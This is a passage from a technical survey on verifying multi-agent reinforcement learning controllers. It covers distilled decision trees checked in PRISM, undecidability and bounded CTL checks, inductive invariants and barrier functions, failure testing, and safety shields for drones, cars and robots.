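1. **Features.** The researchers define 50 quantities that a tree may ask about, such as the distance to the nearest target or the messages just received. Trees that could use only the raw observations matched the network's action 78.2% of the time.
2. **Distillation.** They record 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes and fit a tree to each drone's network. The trees have about 1,800 questions each and match the network in 97.9% of new cases.
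3. **Translation.** A program turns each tree into a PRISM model. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a probability that averages 0.94 and otherwise picks a different action at random. This randomness stands in for the cases in which tree and network disagree.
4. **Checking in pairs.** PRISM computes the collision probability for two drones at a time, and the researchers add up the results for all pairs.

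The last stage makes the check feasible. The probability that at least one pair of drones collides is at most the sum of the probabilities for each pair. Five drones form ten pairs, and seven form 21. For three drones, the researchers could also check the whole team at once. The sum gave 0.12% and the direct check 0.10%, so adding up the pairs lost little precision.

Checking five drones took 52 minutes, and checking seven took 3 hours 46 minutes. Each pairwise model has about 160,000 reachable states, according to the paper. This is surprisingly few, because two drones can be placed on the grid in 400², or 160,000, ways, and the state also includes the time, the messages and the targets captured so far.

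Of 18 PCTL properties, 16 held for the team of five. These include all five safety properties:

| Safety property | Required | Computed |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% |
| A drone leaves the area | at most 5% | 2.1% |
| All drones keep the minimum distance throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% |
| The team gets stuck | at most 2% | 0.8% |
| The team stays within communication range throughout | at least 90% | 94.3% |

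The model captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%, and the drones specialised in different roles less often than required.

The form of the messages made a large difference to verification. Farooq and Iqbal also trained drones that send lists of real numbers instead of one of 128 symbols. These teams did their task about equally well, but their trees matched the networks only 85% to 86% of the time, and checking them took about three hours. A tree can test whether a message was symbol 17, but it has to split a range of real numbers at some threshold. So it may help to consider verification before training begins.

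### What the drone result guarantees

The tree and the network behave identically until the first time they disagree. If they disagree with probability ε at each of H steps, the probability of any disagreement during an episode is at most H × ε. Farooq and Iqbal use this argument to bound the network's collision probability:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε.

With 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, the last term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, or about four disagreements per drone. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, as they acknowledge. It also counts the disagreements of only one tree, and the same argument for five trees gives 21. To keep the bound below 1%, even a single tree would have to match its network in 99.9965% of decisions, rather than the current 97.9%.

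Farooq and Iqbal report that only 7% of the disagreements between the tree and the network arise when another drone is within two cells, and they believe this is why the safety results carry over. Their argument would be stronger if they also reported how often drones are that close. If it were 1% of the time, the tree would disagree with the network in about 15% of those situations. They also train their trees only to match the network's actions on its own episodes, without VIPER's extra weight on the dangerous states.

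Another weakness of the pairwise checks is that the behaviour of two drones depends on the messages and positions of the others, which the pairwise model does not track individually. Farooq and Iqbal replace the other drones with a statistical model estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. The model sorts each drone's situation into 48 types by its region of the grid, the number of its neighbours and their distance, with a median of 87 observations per type. If a drone makes a certain move 1% of the time in some situation, there is about a 42% chance that the move will not appear in 87 observations. Such an estimate does not satisfy the assume-guarantee rule, and Farooq and Iqbal state that they do not claim a conservative bound.

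The paper does offer a worst-case calculation, but it contains a mistake. When the researchers used only half of the episodes, the computed collision probability changed by 0.08 percentage points. They take this as the largest error for one pair of drones and multiply it by the 21 pairs in a seven-drone team, which gives 1.68 points. They conclude that the total stays well below the 1% limit, but this error alone exceeds it. Adding the 0.41% they computed for seven drones brings the total to 2.09%. For five drones, the same calculation gives 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1%, which is also above the limit.

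The change of 0.08 points seems to refer to the whole team's collision probability, in which case there was no reason to multiply it. But it is only the change seen in one experiment, and nothing shows that the true error cannot be larger.

### The reply from simulation

Farooq and Iqbal base their case on a comparison with the real networks, which they ran for 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Property | Computed from the trees | Simulated with the networks |
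|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone leaves the area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum distance kept | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| All three targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The three safety results differ by at most 0.6 points. The paper says these differences lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each is larger than the margin of error listed beside it, and the one for minimum distance is about twice its margin. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain them. In the researchers' favour, the trees gave the more pessimistic number every time.

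This is good evidence that the trees represent the networks reasonably well on this task. However, the simulation makes the trees less necessary. It estimates collisions at 0.2%, with a margin of 0.09 percentage points, which puts the networks below the 1% limit without any tree, neighbour model or sum over pairs. The tree model is still useful for finding which rules lead to collisions, and the researchers can rerun it for other starting positions without training new trees.

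All these percentages are averages over random starting positions for the drones, so an average of 0.3% could include a few arrangements from which a collision is almost certain. Farooq and Iqbal say their results do not cover drones that start in a cluster or at the edge of the area.

They also propose a way to get a real upper bound. Each step in the neighbour model would have a probability range that contains the true value with 99% confidence, instead of a single estimate, and PRISM would search for the worst combination of values within these ranges. They expect this to raise the computed collision probability from 0.3% to about 0.8%, which would still meet the limit, and to make the check take two to three times as long.

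This would deal with much of the uncertainty about the neighbours. But with 48 types of situation and a 1% chance of error for each range, the chance that at least one range is wrong could be as high as 48%, so each range would have to be wider. The disagreement between trees and networks would remain unless the ranges covered the networks' choices too.

### Why these properties are written in PCTL

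Farooq and Iqbal could not have proved AG not-collision for their drones, because it is false. Drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.2% of the simulated episodes, and any one of those episodes is a counterexample. A finer grid, a better tree or a faster model checker would not change this. PCTL can express the weaker requirement that the probability of a collision during an episode is at most 1%, which the drones can meet.

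That result is less reassuring the more often the drones fly. At 0.2% per mission, a fleet that flies 1,000 independent missions has an 86% chance of at least one collision. At the permitted 1%, it would average about ten collisions.

This model could not prove the CTL formula even if the networks never caused a collision. At any leaf where the tree's action has a probability below 1, the model also allows every other action. Two drones side by side can then move into the same cell, and AG not-collision fails however small the probability of that happening. The random actions are a sensible way to estimate risk, but they add collisions that the trees and networks might never cause.

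The formula also depends on how the model defines a collision. In the drone model, two drones collide only if they are in the same cell at the same step. Swapping cells doesn't count as a collision, just as in the four-column corridor, so a collision probability of zero would not rule out a crash between steps.

CTL can still be used in a finite world. COOL-MC's chain for the three trains contains only steps that the networks and the modelled malfunctions can produce, so the absence of a crash state proves AG not-crash for that model. A similar proof would be possible for the drones if the decision trees controlled them and the model took exactly the action at each leaf. In the three-drone case, where the whole team fits into one model, a checker could then decide AG not-collision without estimates of how neighbours behave.

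## Checking the network directly: undecidability, bounded horizons and invariants

COOL-MC gets an exact answer because its worlds have finitely many states. When positions and speeds are real numbers, a verifier can avoid building a finite model by writing the network and the equations of motion as one set of constraints and using a solver to look for a run that violates the requirement. Akintunde and colleagues developed this approach for CTL formulas about a single neural agent. They also proved a limit that applies to every verification method, including those that build finite models.

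### Why no method settles every case

When the agent is a ReLU network and the environment is piecewise linear, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a formula AF p holds. The proof shows that these systems can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine eventually halts.

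The tape has unlimited cells and the system has only four variables, so the proof stores the tape in the decimal digits of two real numbers, L and R. The tape symbols are 0, 1 and 2. One variable holds the machine's internal state and another holds the symbol s under its head. The digits of L are the symbols to the left of the head, starting with the nearest, and the digits of R are those to the right.

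Suppose the tape reads 1 2 **1** 0 2, with the head on the middle cell. Then L = 0.21, s = 1 and R = 0.02. If the machine's rule is to write a 2 and move right, the variables change as follows:

- L′ = (2 + L)/10 = 0.221, which puts the new symbol in front of the others.
- s′ = ⌊10R⌋ = 0, which is the first digit of R.
- R′ = 10R − s′ = 0.2, which removes that digit.

The tape now reads 1 2 2 **0** 2, as it should. A left move works the same way with L and R swapped.

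Rounding down seems to require a jump, and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. But with only three symbols, 10R always lies just above 0, 1 or 2 and never more than 0.23 above. The network has to be right only there, and four neurons are enough:

⌊x⌋ = 2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 1)) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 4)).

The environment can simulate the machine while the network outputs a constant, or the network can simulate it while the environment copies its output. The system has one initial state and only one run, so AF halted is true exactly when the machine halts. If we label the halting state "collision", AG not-collision is true exactly when the machine never halts, so no algorithm can decide collision avoidance for all such systems either. Hosseini and colleagues state a corresponding result for LTL formulas about teams with memory.

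This also means that every sound method fails to prove safety for some safe systems. Suppose a sound method could eventually find a proof for every safe system. We could then run it alongside a simulation of the Turing machine. If the machine halts, the simulation would show this, and otherwise the method would find a proof. One of the two would always finish, which would solve the halting problem. Refinement of a finite abstraction, for example, may go on splitting cells forever. The theorem does not prevent such a method from proving safety for many systems that engineers care about.

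The proof also relies on unlimited precision, because the hundredth cell of the tape is stored in the hundredth decimal place. An ordinary computer stores about 16 significant digits per number, so a simulation of the team has finitely many states and the theorem does not apply to it. This helps little in practice, because four 64-bit numbers have about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

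The problem becomes decidable if the formula covers only a fixed number of steps and the environment has a limited number of possible responses to each action. In bounded CTL, AXᵏ p means that p holds after k steps on all paths, and EXᵏ p means that p holds after k steps on some path. The other operators follow from these. For example, AGᵏ p is short for AX¹ p ∧ AX² p ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ p.

Take the follower with the single neuron, and suppose the leader widens the gap by 0, 0.5 or 1 m at each tick. To check that the gap stays at 1 m or more for two ticks, a verifier looks for numbers that satisfy all of these conditions:

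- 1 ≤ d₀ ≤ 10
- d₁ = d₀ + w₀ − u(d₀)
- d₂ = d₁ + w₁ − u(d₁)
- d₁ < 1 or d₂ < 1

The mixed-integer encoding turns each use of the network into linear inequalities and represents the choices of w₀ and w₁ with additional integer variables. (Solvers accept ≤ but not <, so in practice the limit would be slightly below 1 m.) Any solution describes a real run of the model that violates the requirement, so there are no spurious counterexamples. If there is no solution, the requirement holds for two ticks from every starting gap, but this does not show whether it holds at the third.

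Akintunde and colleagues tried two ways of handling the environment's choices. The monolithic encoding is one large program in which the solver selects them. The compositional encoding writes a separate program for each sequence of choices, nine in this example and up to 3ᵏ for k ticks. Each program is smaller, several processors can share the work, and the search can stop at the first violation.

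Checking bounded safety is coNP-complete. A violation is quick to check given the starting state and the k steps, but showing that none exists may take exponential time. This is already true for k = 1, because questions about a single decision of a ReLU network can be that hard.

Formulas that mix A and E are probably harder. Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking bounded CTL in general is PSPACE-hard and lies in coNEXPTIME, the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a certificate of at most exponential length. Their hardness proof encodes quantified Boolean formulas as runs of a system. The network picks a variable that has no value yet, and the environment makes it true or false. Once all variables have values, the network counts the satisfied clauses. The statement "for every x there is a y that satisfies all the clauses" becomes a CTL formula that begins with AX EX.

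The same mixture also makes the constraint program larger. To refute a claim that some path succeeds, the solver must show that every path fails, so the monolithic program needs a copy of the constraints for every branch. With three choices per step, ten steps produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches.

### A frozen lake and a descending aircraft

Akintunde and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to cross the three-by-three frozen lake, which has two holes. Their tool, VenMAS, proved that the agent avoids both holes however it slips. It also found that the agent cannot guarantee to be at the goal after any of the numbers of steps they tried, from one to ten. The safety proofs took these times, with a limit of one hour:

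| Steps | One large program | Separate programs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 241 s | 1.2 s |
| 8 | 3,476 s | 10 s |
| 9 | over 1 hour | 33 s |
| 10 | over 1 hour | 111 s |

The time for the separate programs roughly triples with each step because each step has three possible outcomes. The single program does much worse because its bounds must cover all three outcomes at once. If the agent may slip from the middle tile to any of three others, the merged bounds also allow combinations that correspond to no tile, and the errors grow as the bounds pass through the network again.

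The result is stronger than a ten-step guarantee because the lake has only nine tiles. A shortest route never visits a tile twice, so the agent needs at most eight steps to get to any tile it can reach. The eight-step proof therefore shows that AG not-in-hole holds for all time. COOL-MC's method would prove this with at most nine runs of the network, so the example tests the encoding on a problem that can be solved without it.

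The second test, VerticalCAS, has real-valued heights and climb rates. The controlled aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it, 25 seconds before the two are horizontally close. When the controlled aircraft isn't yet following the advisory, the pilot responds with one of three accelerations. The two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds.

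With an initial climb rate of −19.5 feet per second, the requirement holds at every second from 1 to 10. With −22.5, it fails at the third second. VenMAS returned a run in which the system issues a climb advisory at each step and the pilot accelerates upwards at about 8 feet per second squared, the gentlest permitted response. The aircraft has stopped descending after three seconds, but by then the separation has fallen from 129 feet to 97.7.

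This run is not a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft are still 22 seconds from being horizontally close. Akintunde and colleagues report that the aircraft eventually recovers after such violations, so the result does not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs for their own VerticalCAS networks. The "safe" result covers only ten seconds and three accelerations from a continuous range, and the solver treats a constraint as satisfied even if it is off by up to one millionth.

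Here the single program was faster. At −19.5 feet per second, it solved the tenth step in half a second, while the separate programs took 170 seconds, because the bounds on height and climb rate stayed tight. Starting states near the border between safe and unsafe were much harder. At −40, the tenth step took 29 minutes, and at −43.5 the solver ran out of time.

Both tests involve only one learned agent. Akintunde and other colleagues also developed a method for several agents, but according to Hosseini and colleagues, it too covers only formulas with a fixed horizon and networks without memory.

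### Proofs for all time

A proof that covers every future step does not have to follow every future step. It can use an inductive invariant, which is a set of states with three properties:

1. It contains every initial state.
2. It contains no bad state.
3. No step leads out of it.

A run that starts in such a set never leaves it, so it never reaches a bad state. For the follower, the set of all gaps of at least 1 m is an inductive invariant because, as shown earlier, d − u(d) is at least 1 whenever d is, and the leader can only widen the gap. Checking this took one step of reasoning about the network, although the set contains infinitely many gaps and the conclusion covers infinitely many ticks.

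The set of states a safe system can reach is always an inductive invariant. This does not contradict the undecidability theorem, because that set may have no description that a program can find or check. For a Turing machine that never halts, the set may contain infinitely many different tapes.

The set of all states that are not bad is often too large to be an invariant. Suppose a robot is d metres from a wall and moves at a whole number v of metres per tick. At each tick it moves v metres, and then its network either keeps the speed or reduces it by 1. A robot 3 m from the wall at a speed of 4 has not crashed yet, but it will at the next tick. Stopping from speed v takes v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 metres, so a better candidate is the set where

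B(d, v) = d − v(v + 1)/2 ≥ 0.

B is a barrier function, so it must be at least 0 in every initial state and below 0 in every bad state, and if it is at least 0 now, it must still be at least 0 at the next tick. B stays the same when the robot brakes and falls by v when the robot keeps its speed. The third condition therefore requires the network to brake whenever B is at least 0 but less than v. For example, at 12 m from the wall and a speed of 4, B is 2, so the network must brake.

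This reduces a question about endless runs to one about a single decision, which ordinary network verifiers can handle. In continuous time, a common condition limits how fast B may fall as it approaches zero, so the proof also covers the time between ticks.

The condition still has to hold throughout the region, and one missed state can invalidate the proof. A barrier function for a whole team of five robots with four variables each requires a check over a 20-dimensional region. A verifier may have to split that region many times before its bounds are tight enough, though it doesn't have to list all 10²⁰ cells.

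Researchers also have to find the function. For one robot, they can derive it from the braking distance, but few learned controllers follow such a simple rule. Researchers therefore often train a second network to serve as the barrier function, and then have to verify that network as well. Marzari and colleagues conclude in their survey that these methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

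### Searching for invariants and loops

Hosseini and colleagues search automatically for invariants in systems with several agents whose networks may have memory. One method starts with the initial states and computes the set of states after one step, two steps and so on. If a new set lies within the union of the earlier ones, that union is an invariant. For the follower, gaps of 1 to 10 m lead to gaps of 1 to 7 m, so this method finds an invariant after one step.

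A second search starts with every state in the model, reachable or not, and applies the same steps. If the system can only be in safe states after five steps from any state, then only the earlier steps from the real initial states need a separate check. This suits controllers that recover from unsafe states. It would fail for the follower, because a gap of 0.5 m can stay at 0.5 m forever.

"Eventually" properties need different evidence. To refute AF home, the program looks for a lasso, which is a run that returns to an earlier state without having been home and can therefore repeat forever. This search needs the exact mixed-integer encoding, because two over-approximated sets of states can overlap even when no run revisits a state. The search can also miss violations, since a run through real-valued states may avoid home forever without exactly repeating a state.

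These methods give the following kinds of evidence:

| Formula | Evidence that it is true | Evidence that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| AG not-bad | an inductive invariant | a run to a bad state within k steps |
| AF home | every run gets home within k steps | a lasso, or an invariant that contains no home state |

The program can answer "unknown" in every case. The method also covers only LTL, so it cannot check AG EF home. Bounded CTL can check versions of that formula, but only up to a fixed number of steps.

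### What the searches have proved

The proofs that hold for all time concern single agents. In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether, if the cart starts at the centre with the pole upright, the pole always stays within a given angle while the cart stays near the centre. They replaced the nonlinear physics with a piecewise-linear approximation, so their results apply to that approximation.

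For a recurrent network with two layers of 16 neurons, the program proved all four angle limits in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a network with a single layer of 16, it found a violation of every limit in two to three seconds. For a single layer of 32, it proved the tightest limit, 4.5 degrees, in 41 seconds, but timed out after 10,000 seconds on the limits of 6 and 18 degrees. A pole that always stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6 and 18, so the timeouts came from difficulty in the program's search.

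Bounded checks have become considerably faster. Hosseini and colleagues compared three methods on a lunar lander that has to stay within 9 degrees of upright in wind, again with a recurrent network:

| Steps | Copying the network once per step | Encoding the memory directly | Adding bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 s | 14 s | 0.1 s |
| 5 | 7,972 s | 80 s | 50 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 2,241 s | 553 s |

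The last column shows their new method. Before the solver starts, it quickly computes bounds for every step, which often determine whether a neuron is on or off. Even so, it would cover only one second of operation for a lander that makes ten decisions per second.

The multi-agent test uses Simple Spread, a task from the PettingZoo library in which agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Hosseini and colleagues checked teams of two and four recurrent agents for up to nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

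The paper checks two requirements, both about the first agent only. The first is that the agent settles near a landmark within t steps and stays there for t steps. The second is that, from each of the first t steps, the agent comes near a landmark within another t steps. The paper reports that the first requirement holds and the second fails. These results can't both be right. An agent that satisfies the first requirement also satisfies the second, because its stay near a landmark overlaps every period in which the second requires a visit. The two labels may have been swapped.

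This work shows that a solver can handle the joint behaviour of four small recurrent networks over a few steps. But neither requirement concerns collisions, so the work does not prove that a team avoids them, either for nine steps or for all time.

### Estimates for recurrent teams

The classifier that Marzari and Marchesini use to pick out realistic hidden states makes a large difference to their estimates. They tested it on an agent that navigates a small grid and must not choose an action that leads to a collision:

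| Method | 4×4 grid | 8×8 grid | 16×16 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation with the classifier | 1.43%, 216 s | 13.0%, 1,051 s | no result in 45 min |
| Random hidden states, no classifier | 23.9%, 0.02 s | 21.2%, 0.02 s | 4.9%, 0.02 s |
| Random hidden states, with the classifier | 1.42%, 0.03 s | 13.4%, 0.02 s | 0.8%, 0.02 s |

The percentages are shares of hidden states that lead to an undesired action. Without the classifier, most of the apparent failures on the smallest grid come from hidden states that the agent could never reach.

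For teams, they tested two agents that push a box together. Both should choose "push" when they stand in front of the box. On a 10×10 grid, the estimated failure rate of the worse agent was 1.18%, with an error of up to 1.76 percentage points at 99% confidence. On a 20×20 grid, it was 1.73%, with an error of up to 2.12 points. In both cases the possible error is larger than the estimate, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate. Each calculation took less than 0.05 seconds.

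More samples would narrow the range, but halving the sampling error takes four times as many. Measuring a failure rate of about one in a million would require a sampling error about that small, and so more than 2 × 10¹² samples at 99% confidence. The classifier adds its own error, and it learns only from memories that arose during training. Like the PCTL results on distilled trees, these estimates cannot establish AG not-collision.

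Only three of the approaches compared in the July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues cover more than a single decision. There are no standard benchmarks for verification over several steps, which makes progress difficult to measure. Teams with competing goals are harder still to verify, because a proof has to allow for opponents who choose their actions strategically. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also don't fit the usual methods, because their attention mechanism is not piecewise linear and their decisions can depend on histories of varying length.

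### Searching for failures without a proof

Testing can handle larger networks and longer runs because it only has to run the agents' controllers. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) searched for starting states from which trained teams of two to six agents do badly. Each network had three hidden layers of 512 neurons, far more neurons than any network in the proofs above.

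During training, each agent's network learns to estimate how much reward the team can still expect, and the method reuses these estimates. The agents share most or all of their reward, so their estimates should roughly agree. If the estimates differ strongly in a starting state, the agents may have incompatible expectations. The program runs an episode from each such state and skips the others, which saves most of the simulation time.

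An episode counted as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% for random starting states. The researchers also tried a genetic search, which recombines and alters the starting positions that gave the worst results. For agents that trained separately, these shares of the executed episodes failed:

| Task | Agents | Random starts | Genetic search | Genetic search, only where estimates differ |
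|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guides listener to a landmark | 2 | 5.0% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread | 2 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread | 4 | 5.0% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
| Simple Spread | 6 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Knight and wizard fight zombies | 2 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

In the first task, the last method found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250. The method did not help in the zombie game, where the starting positions hardly affect the outcome.

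The signal also misses many failures, so a starting state that the filter skips may still be dangerous. In Simple Spread with two separately trained agents, the estimates differed strongly at the start in only 22% of the failed episodes. They differed strongly only later in another 60% and never did in the remaining 18%. In the zombie game, 63% of the failures occurred without any strong difference.

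A low reward does not reliably indicate that a safety property was violated. In Simple Spread with two separately trained agents, the agents collided in 48% of the failed episodes and in 22% of those that passed. To refute AG not-collision, a tester should therefore search for collisions directly. For these agents, random simulation finds one in almost a quarter of episodes.

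## Designing controllers so that a finite check is enough

When a test finds a collision, engineers have to change the controller, and that change can also make verification easier. The methods described so far start with a network and build a model that covers everything it might do. Engineers can instead check a finite model first, then restrict the network, during training or while it runs, so that the model describes the deployed controller.

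### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield sits between the network and the motors. The network proposes an action, and the shield replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Because a crash can become unavoidable before it happens, the shield keeps the team inside a set W of states from which it can stay safe forever. W is the largest solution of

W = safe ∩ Force(W),

where Force(W) contains every state in which some action keeps the team in W whatever the environment does. A program computes W by the same rounds of removal as EG, but with a stricter condition. EG needs only one next state in the set, so it lets the environment cooperate, while a shield needs an action for which all the next states are in the set.

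On the two-robot ring, suppose a network that always advances drives robot 1. The shield considers both actions at every gap:

| Gap | Next gap if robot 1 stays | Next gap if it advances | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | staying only |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | both |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | both |

W consists of gaps 1, 2 and 3, and the shield blocks only advancing at gap 1. With that action blocked, the reckless network follows the careful rule. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it covers any other network behind the same shield, including one that is still training or one with memory.

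With continuous states, the program must bound the motion for each cell and each action, but it still does not have to bound the network. In the follower example, any move of up to 3 m from a gap of 4 to 5 m leaves at least 1 m, so the shield allows those moves and shortens longer ones.

### What a shield needs

The guarantee depends on the finite model of the dynamics meeting the soundness conditions for abstractions. For example, if the real robot 2 can also reverse by one cell at gaps 1 and 2, the shield above would let robot 1 wait at gap 1 while robot 2 backs into it.

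In the corrected model, neither action is safe at gap 1, so gap 1 drops out of W. Gap 2 drops out next, because both actions there can lead to gap 1. That leaves only gap 3, where the only action the shield allows robot 1 is to stay. Robot 2 also waits at gap 3, so AG not-collision holds, but the team never moves again. Shields of this kind enforce only safety properties, so progress needs a separate check.

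The shield also needs the current state. If the gap reading can be off by one, a reading of 2 may mean the gap is 1, so the shield must block advancing at that reading too. Its commands to the motors must be final and must arrive early enough to take effect in the same tick. The team must also start inside W.

### One shield for the team or one for each robot

A central shield receives all the proposed actions and can allow any safe combination, but it needs constant communication, and its program has to search the joint states. Separate shields avoid both problems but may block far more actions than necessary.

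*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. They could be two robots at a door wide enough for one, where 1 means "go" and 0 means "wait". A central shield has to intervene only when both choose to go. If each robot has its own shield, which must guarantee safety whatever the other robot does, each shield has to make its robot wait, so both wait forever. The robots can use the door only if their shields enforce an agreement, such as "robot 2 waits until robot 1 is through".

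Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, build such agreements with assume-guarantee reasoning. Each agent's shield enforces what the other agents assume about it, whatever its network has learned, so the method does not need bounds on the networks.

The main test uses a line of ten cars. The environment drives the front car, and each of the other nine chooses once a second whether to brake, coast or accelerate. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 m. A car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

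Each car should keep a safe distance from the car ahead, but this can't be enforced for a car with another behind it, because the car behind might hit it. In the model, a crash stops both cars, and the damaged car can then no longer control its distance to the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this, using the same assumption about the next car back. The last car needs no such assumption because there is no car behind it.

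All nine cars can use copies of one shield, so its computation time does not grow with the length of the line:

| Shield | Cars | Largest permitted gap | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 3 | 200 m | less than 3% done after 12 hours |
| Central | 3 | 50 m | 78 minutes |
| One per car | 3 | 50 m | 3 seconds |
| One per car | 10 | 200 m | 6.5 seconds |

If speeds change in steps of 2 m/s and the model records gaps in whole metres, the shield for one car has to cover about 51,000 states. A central shield for three cars would have to cover about 164 million.

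The researchers then trained controllers behind these shields to keep the gaps small, and saw no violations. The best result corresponds to an average gap of about 29 m. For comparison, they trained unshielded neural networks with MAPPO, a standard method for training teams of agents, and penalised every unsafe step. The best of these achieved about 19 m by driving close enough to risk a crash, but many did much worse than the shielded cars because they kept incurring penalties. The 10 m difference may not be due to the shield alone, because the two groups also learned in different ways. The shielded controllers were not neural networks, but this does not affect the safety guarantee.

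In a second test, ten connected chemical production units had to avoid overflowing, and two of them also had to avoid running empty. Computing the shields took less than a second. The shielded controllers had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded networks, so a shield does not always make performance worse.

Both tests use discretised states, and the researchers leave continuous systems to future work. They had to write the local guarantees by hand, which they describe as an art. Some other methods merge the shields of robots that come near each other. According to Brorholt and colleagues, one of these methods looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it does not guarantee safety for all time.

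### When the robots depend on each other

The approach works for the line of cars because the assumptions run in one direction. Adalat and colleagues also allow circular assumptions, in which each agent relies on the others. Each agent receives a rule written in a part of LTL that expresses only safety properties. Their program accepts a set of rules, called a contract, only if the rules together imply the team's safety requirement and the agents can follow them forever.

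The second condition again uses the largest safe set. A state stays in the set only if the program can give each agent a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of listed actions leads to a state in the set. The program checks all the agents' rules at once, so no agent can be the first to break its rule. While the team runs, each agent needs only its own list, provided it can work out that list from what it observes.

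In one of their tests, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. It cannot guarantee this alone, because another agent might step off a plate and close a door behind the runner. An ordinary separate shield therefore keeps the runner out of the doorways. If a rule requires both agents to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner's shield can let it through.

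The program searched for contracts in six environments:

| Environment | Learning agents | Contracts considered | Contracts accepted | Ordinary separate shields for the same requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | 2 | 12,001 | 22 | possible |
| Trains on a single track | 2 | 4,097 | 337 | possible |
| Collecting food together | 2 | 4,097 | 390 | possible |
| Laying routes on a grid | 2 | 4,097 | 81 | impossible |
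| Warehouse robots in a queue | 2 | 1,369 | 16 | impossible |
| Doors and pressure plates | 3 | 2 | 1 | impossible |

In half of these environments, separate shields without agreements could not enforce the requirement. During training, a selection program tries different accepted contracts to find one that gives a high reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so every episode is safe.

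Circular rules require a larger search, because the program has to cover the joint states of the whole team together with the progress of every agent's rule. The line of cars is therefore much smaller than in the earlier study, with two learning cars, speeds of up to 2 and gaps of up to 20. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time needed to find the contracts.

### Approving a plan before training

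The proof by Adalat and colleagues requires a finite model that preserves everything relevant to safety. They cite *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) for a way to build one. This earlier work also uses the finite model to choose a plan before the networks start learning.

Its example has three agents that collect six flags in a building and try to reach an exit without being caught by cameras. The full model has about 820 million states. The abstract model replaces individual moves with longer steps, such as going from a hall to a room. The method then has three stages:

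1. Generate many abstract plans for the whole team.
2. Check each plan against PCTL limits with Storm, and choose one that meets them all.
3. Train the networks to carry out this plan, while a shield blocks every action that departs from it.

El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that the abstraction is sound if it is a bisimulation in which one abstract step may match several concrete ones. The original and abstract models then satisfy the same PCTL formulas, except those that use "next" or count steps. They also give an algorithm that builds such an abstraction by splitting groups of states, if the original model is finite.

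Of 1,000 plans, only one met all the limits. In tests of the trained networks, all three agents reached the exit in 84% of runs, above the required 80%. The cameras caught one agent in 12% of runs and another in 5%, both below the 30% limit. Without the shield, the agents departed from the plan in 61% of training episodes.

These results are good, but the proof covers less than it seems to. A bisimulation requires equal probabilities in both models, but the abstract model used for safety assigns the risk of passing a camera in full view to every passage, even when the agent is partly or fully hidden. This is a sensible, cautious choice, but the theorem doesn't cover it, so it would need a separate argument. The researchers checked the limits on success using the lowest camera risk, so meeting those limits in the model guarantees nothing about the real agents.

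The shield was also switched off after training, so nothing then forces the networks to follow the approved plan. The evidence that they do follow it comes from 10,000 test runs of each trained policy. Keeping the shield on would avoid this gap.

*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues) applies a similar procedure to two simulated robots patrolling a nuclear plant. The robots must visit every room three times without running down their batteries or spending too long in a room with high radiation. An expert writes the abstract model by hand, and PRISM finds a plan that meets the limits. Each robot then learns to choose only among the actions the plan allows.

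Over 200 training episodes, the restricted robots never exceeded the permitted radiation risk and soon kept enough battery charge. Unrestricted robots needed more than 150 episodes before they completed the patrol consistently, and even their final policy used too much battery. The robots learned with tables of values rather than neural networks, which the researchers leave to later work.

Riley and colleagues assume that the abstraction is sound. They use worst-case distances for battery consumption but average times for radiation exposure, so a robot that takes longer than usual in the dangerous room can face a higher risk than they calculated. They state that their guarantees apply to the model and may fail if it does not describe the problem adequately.

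### Networks that cannot see inside a cell

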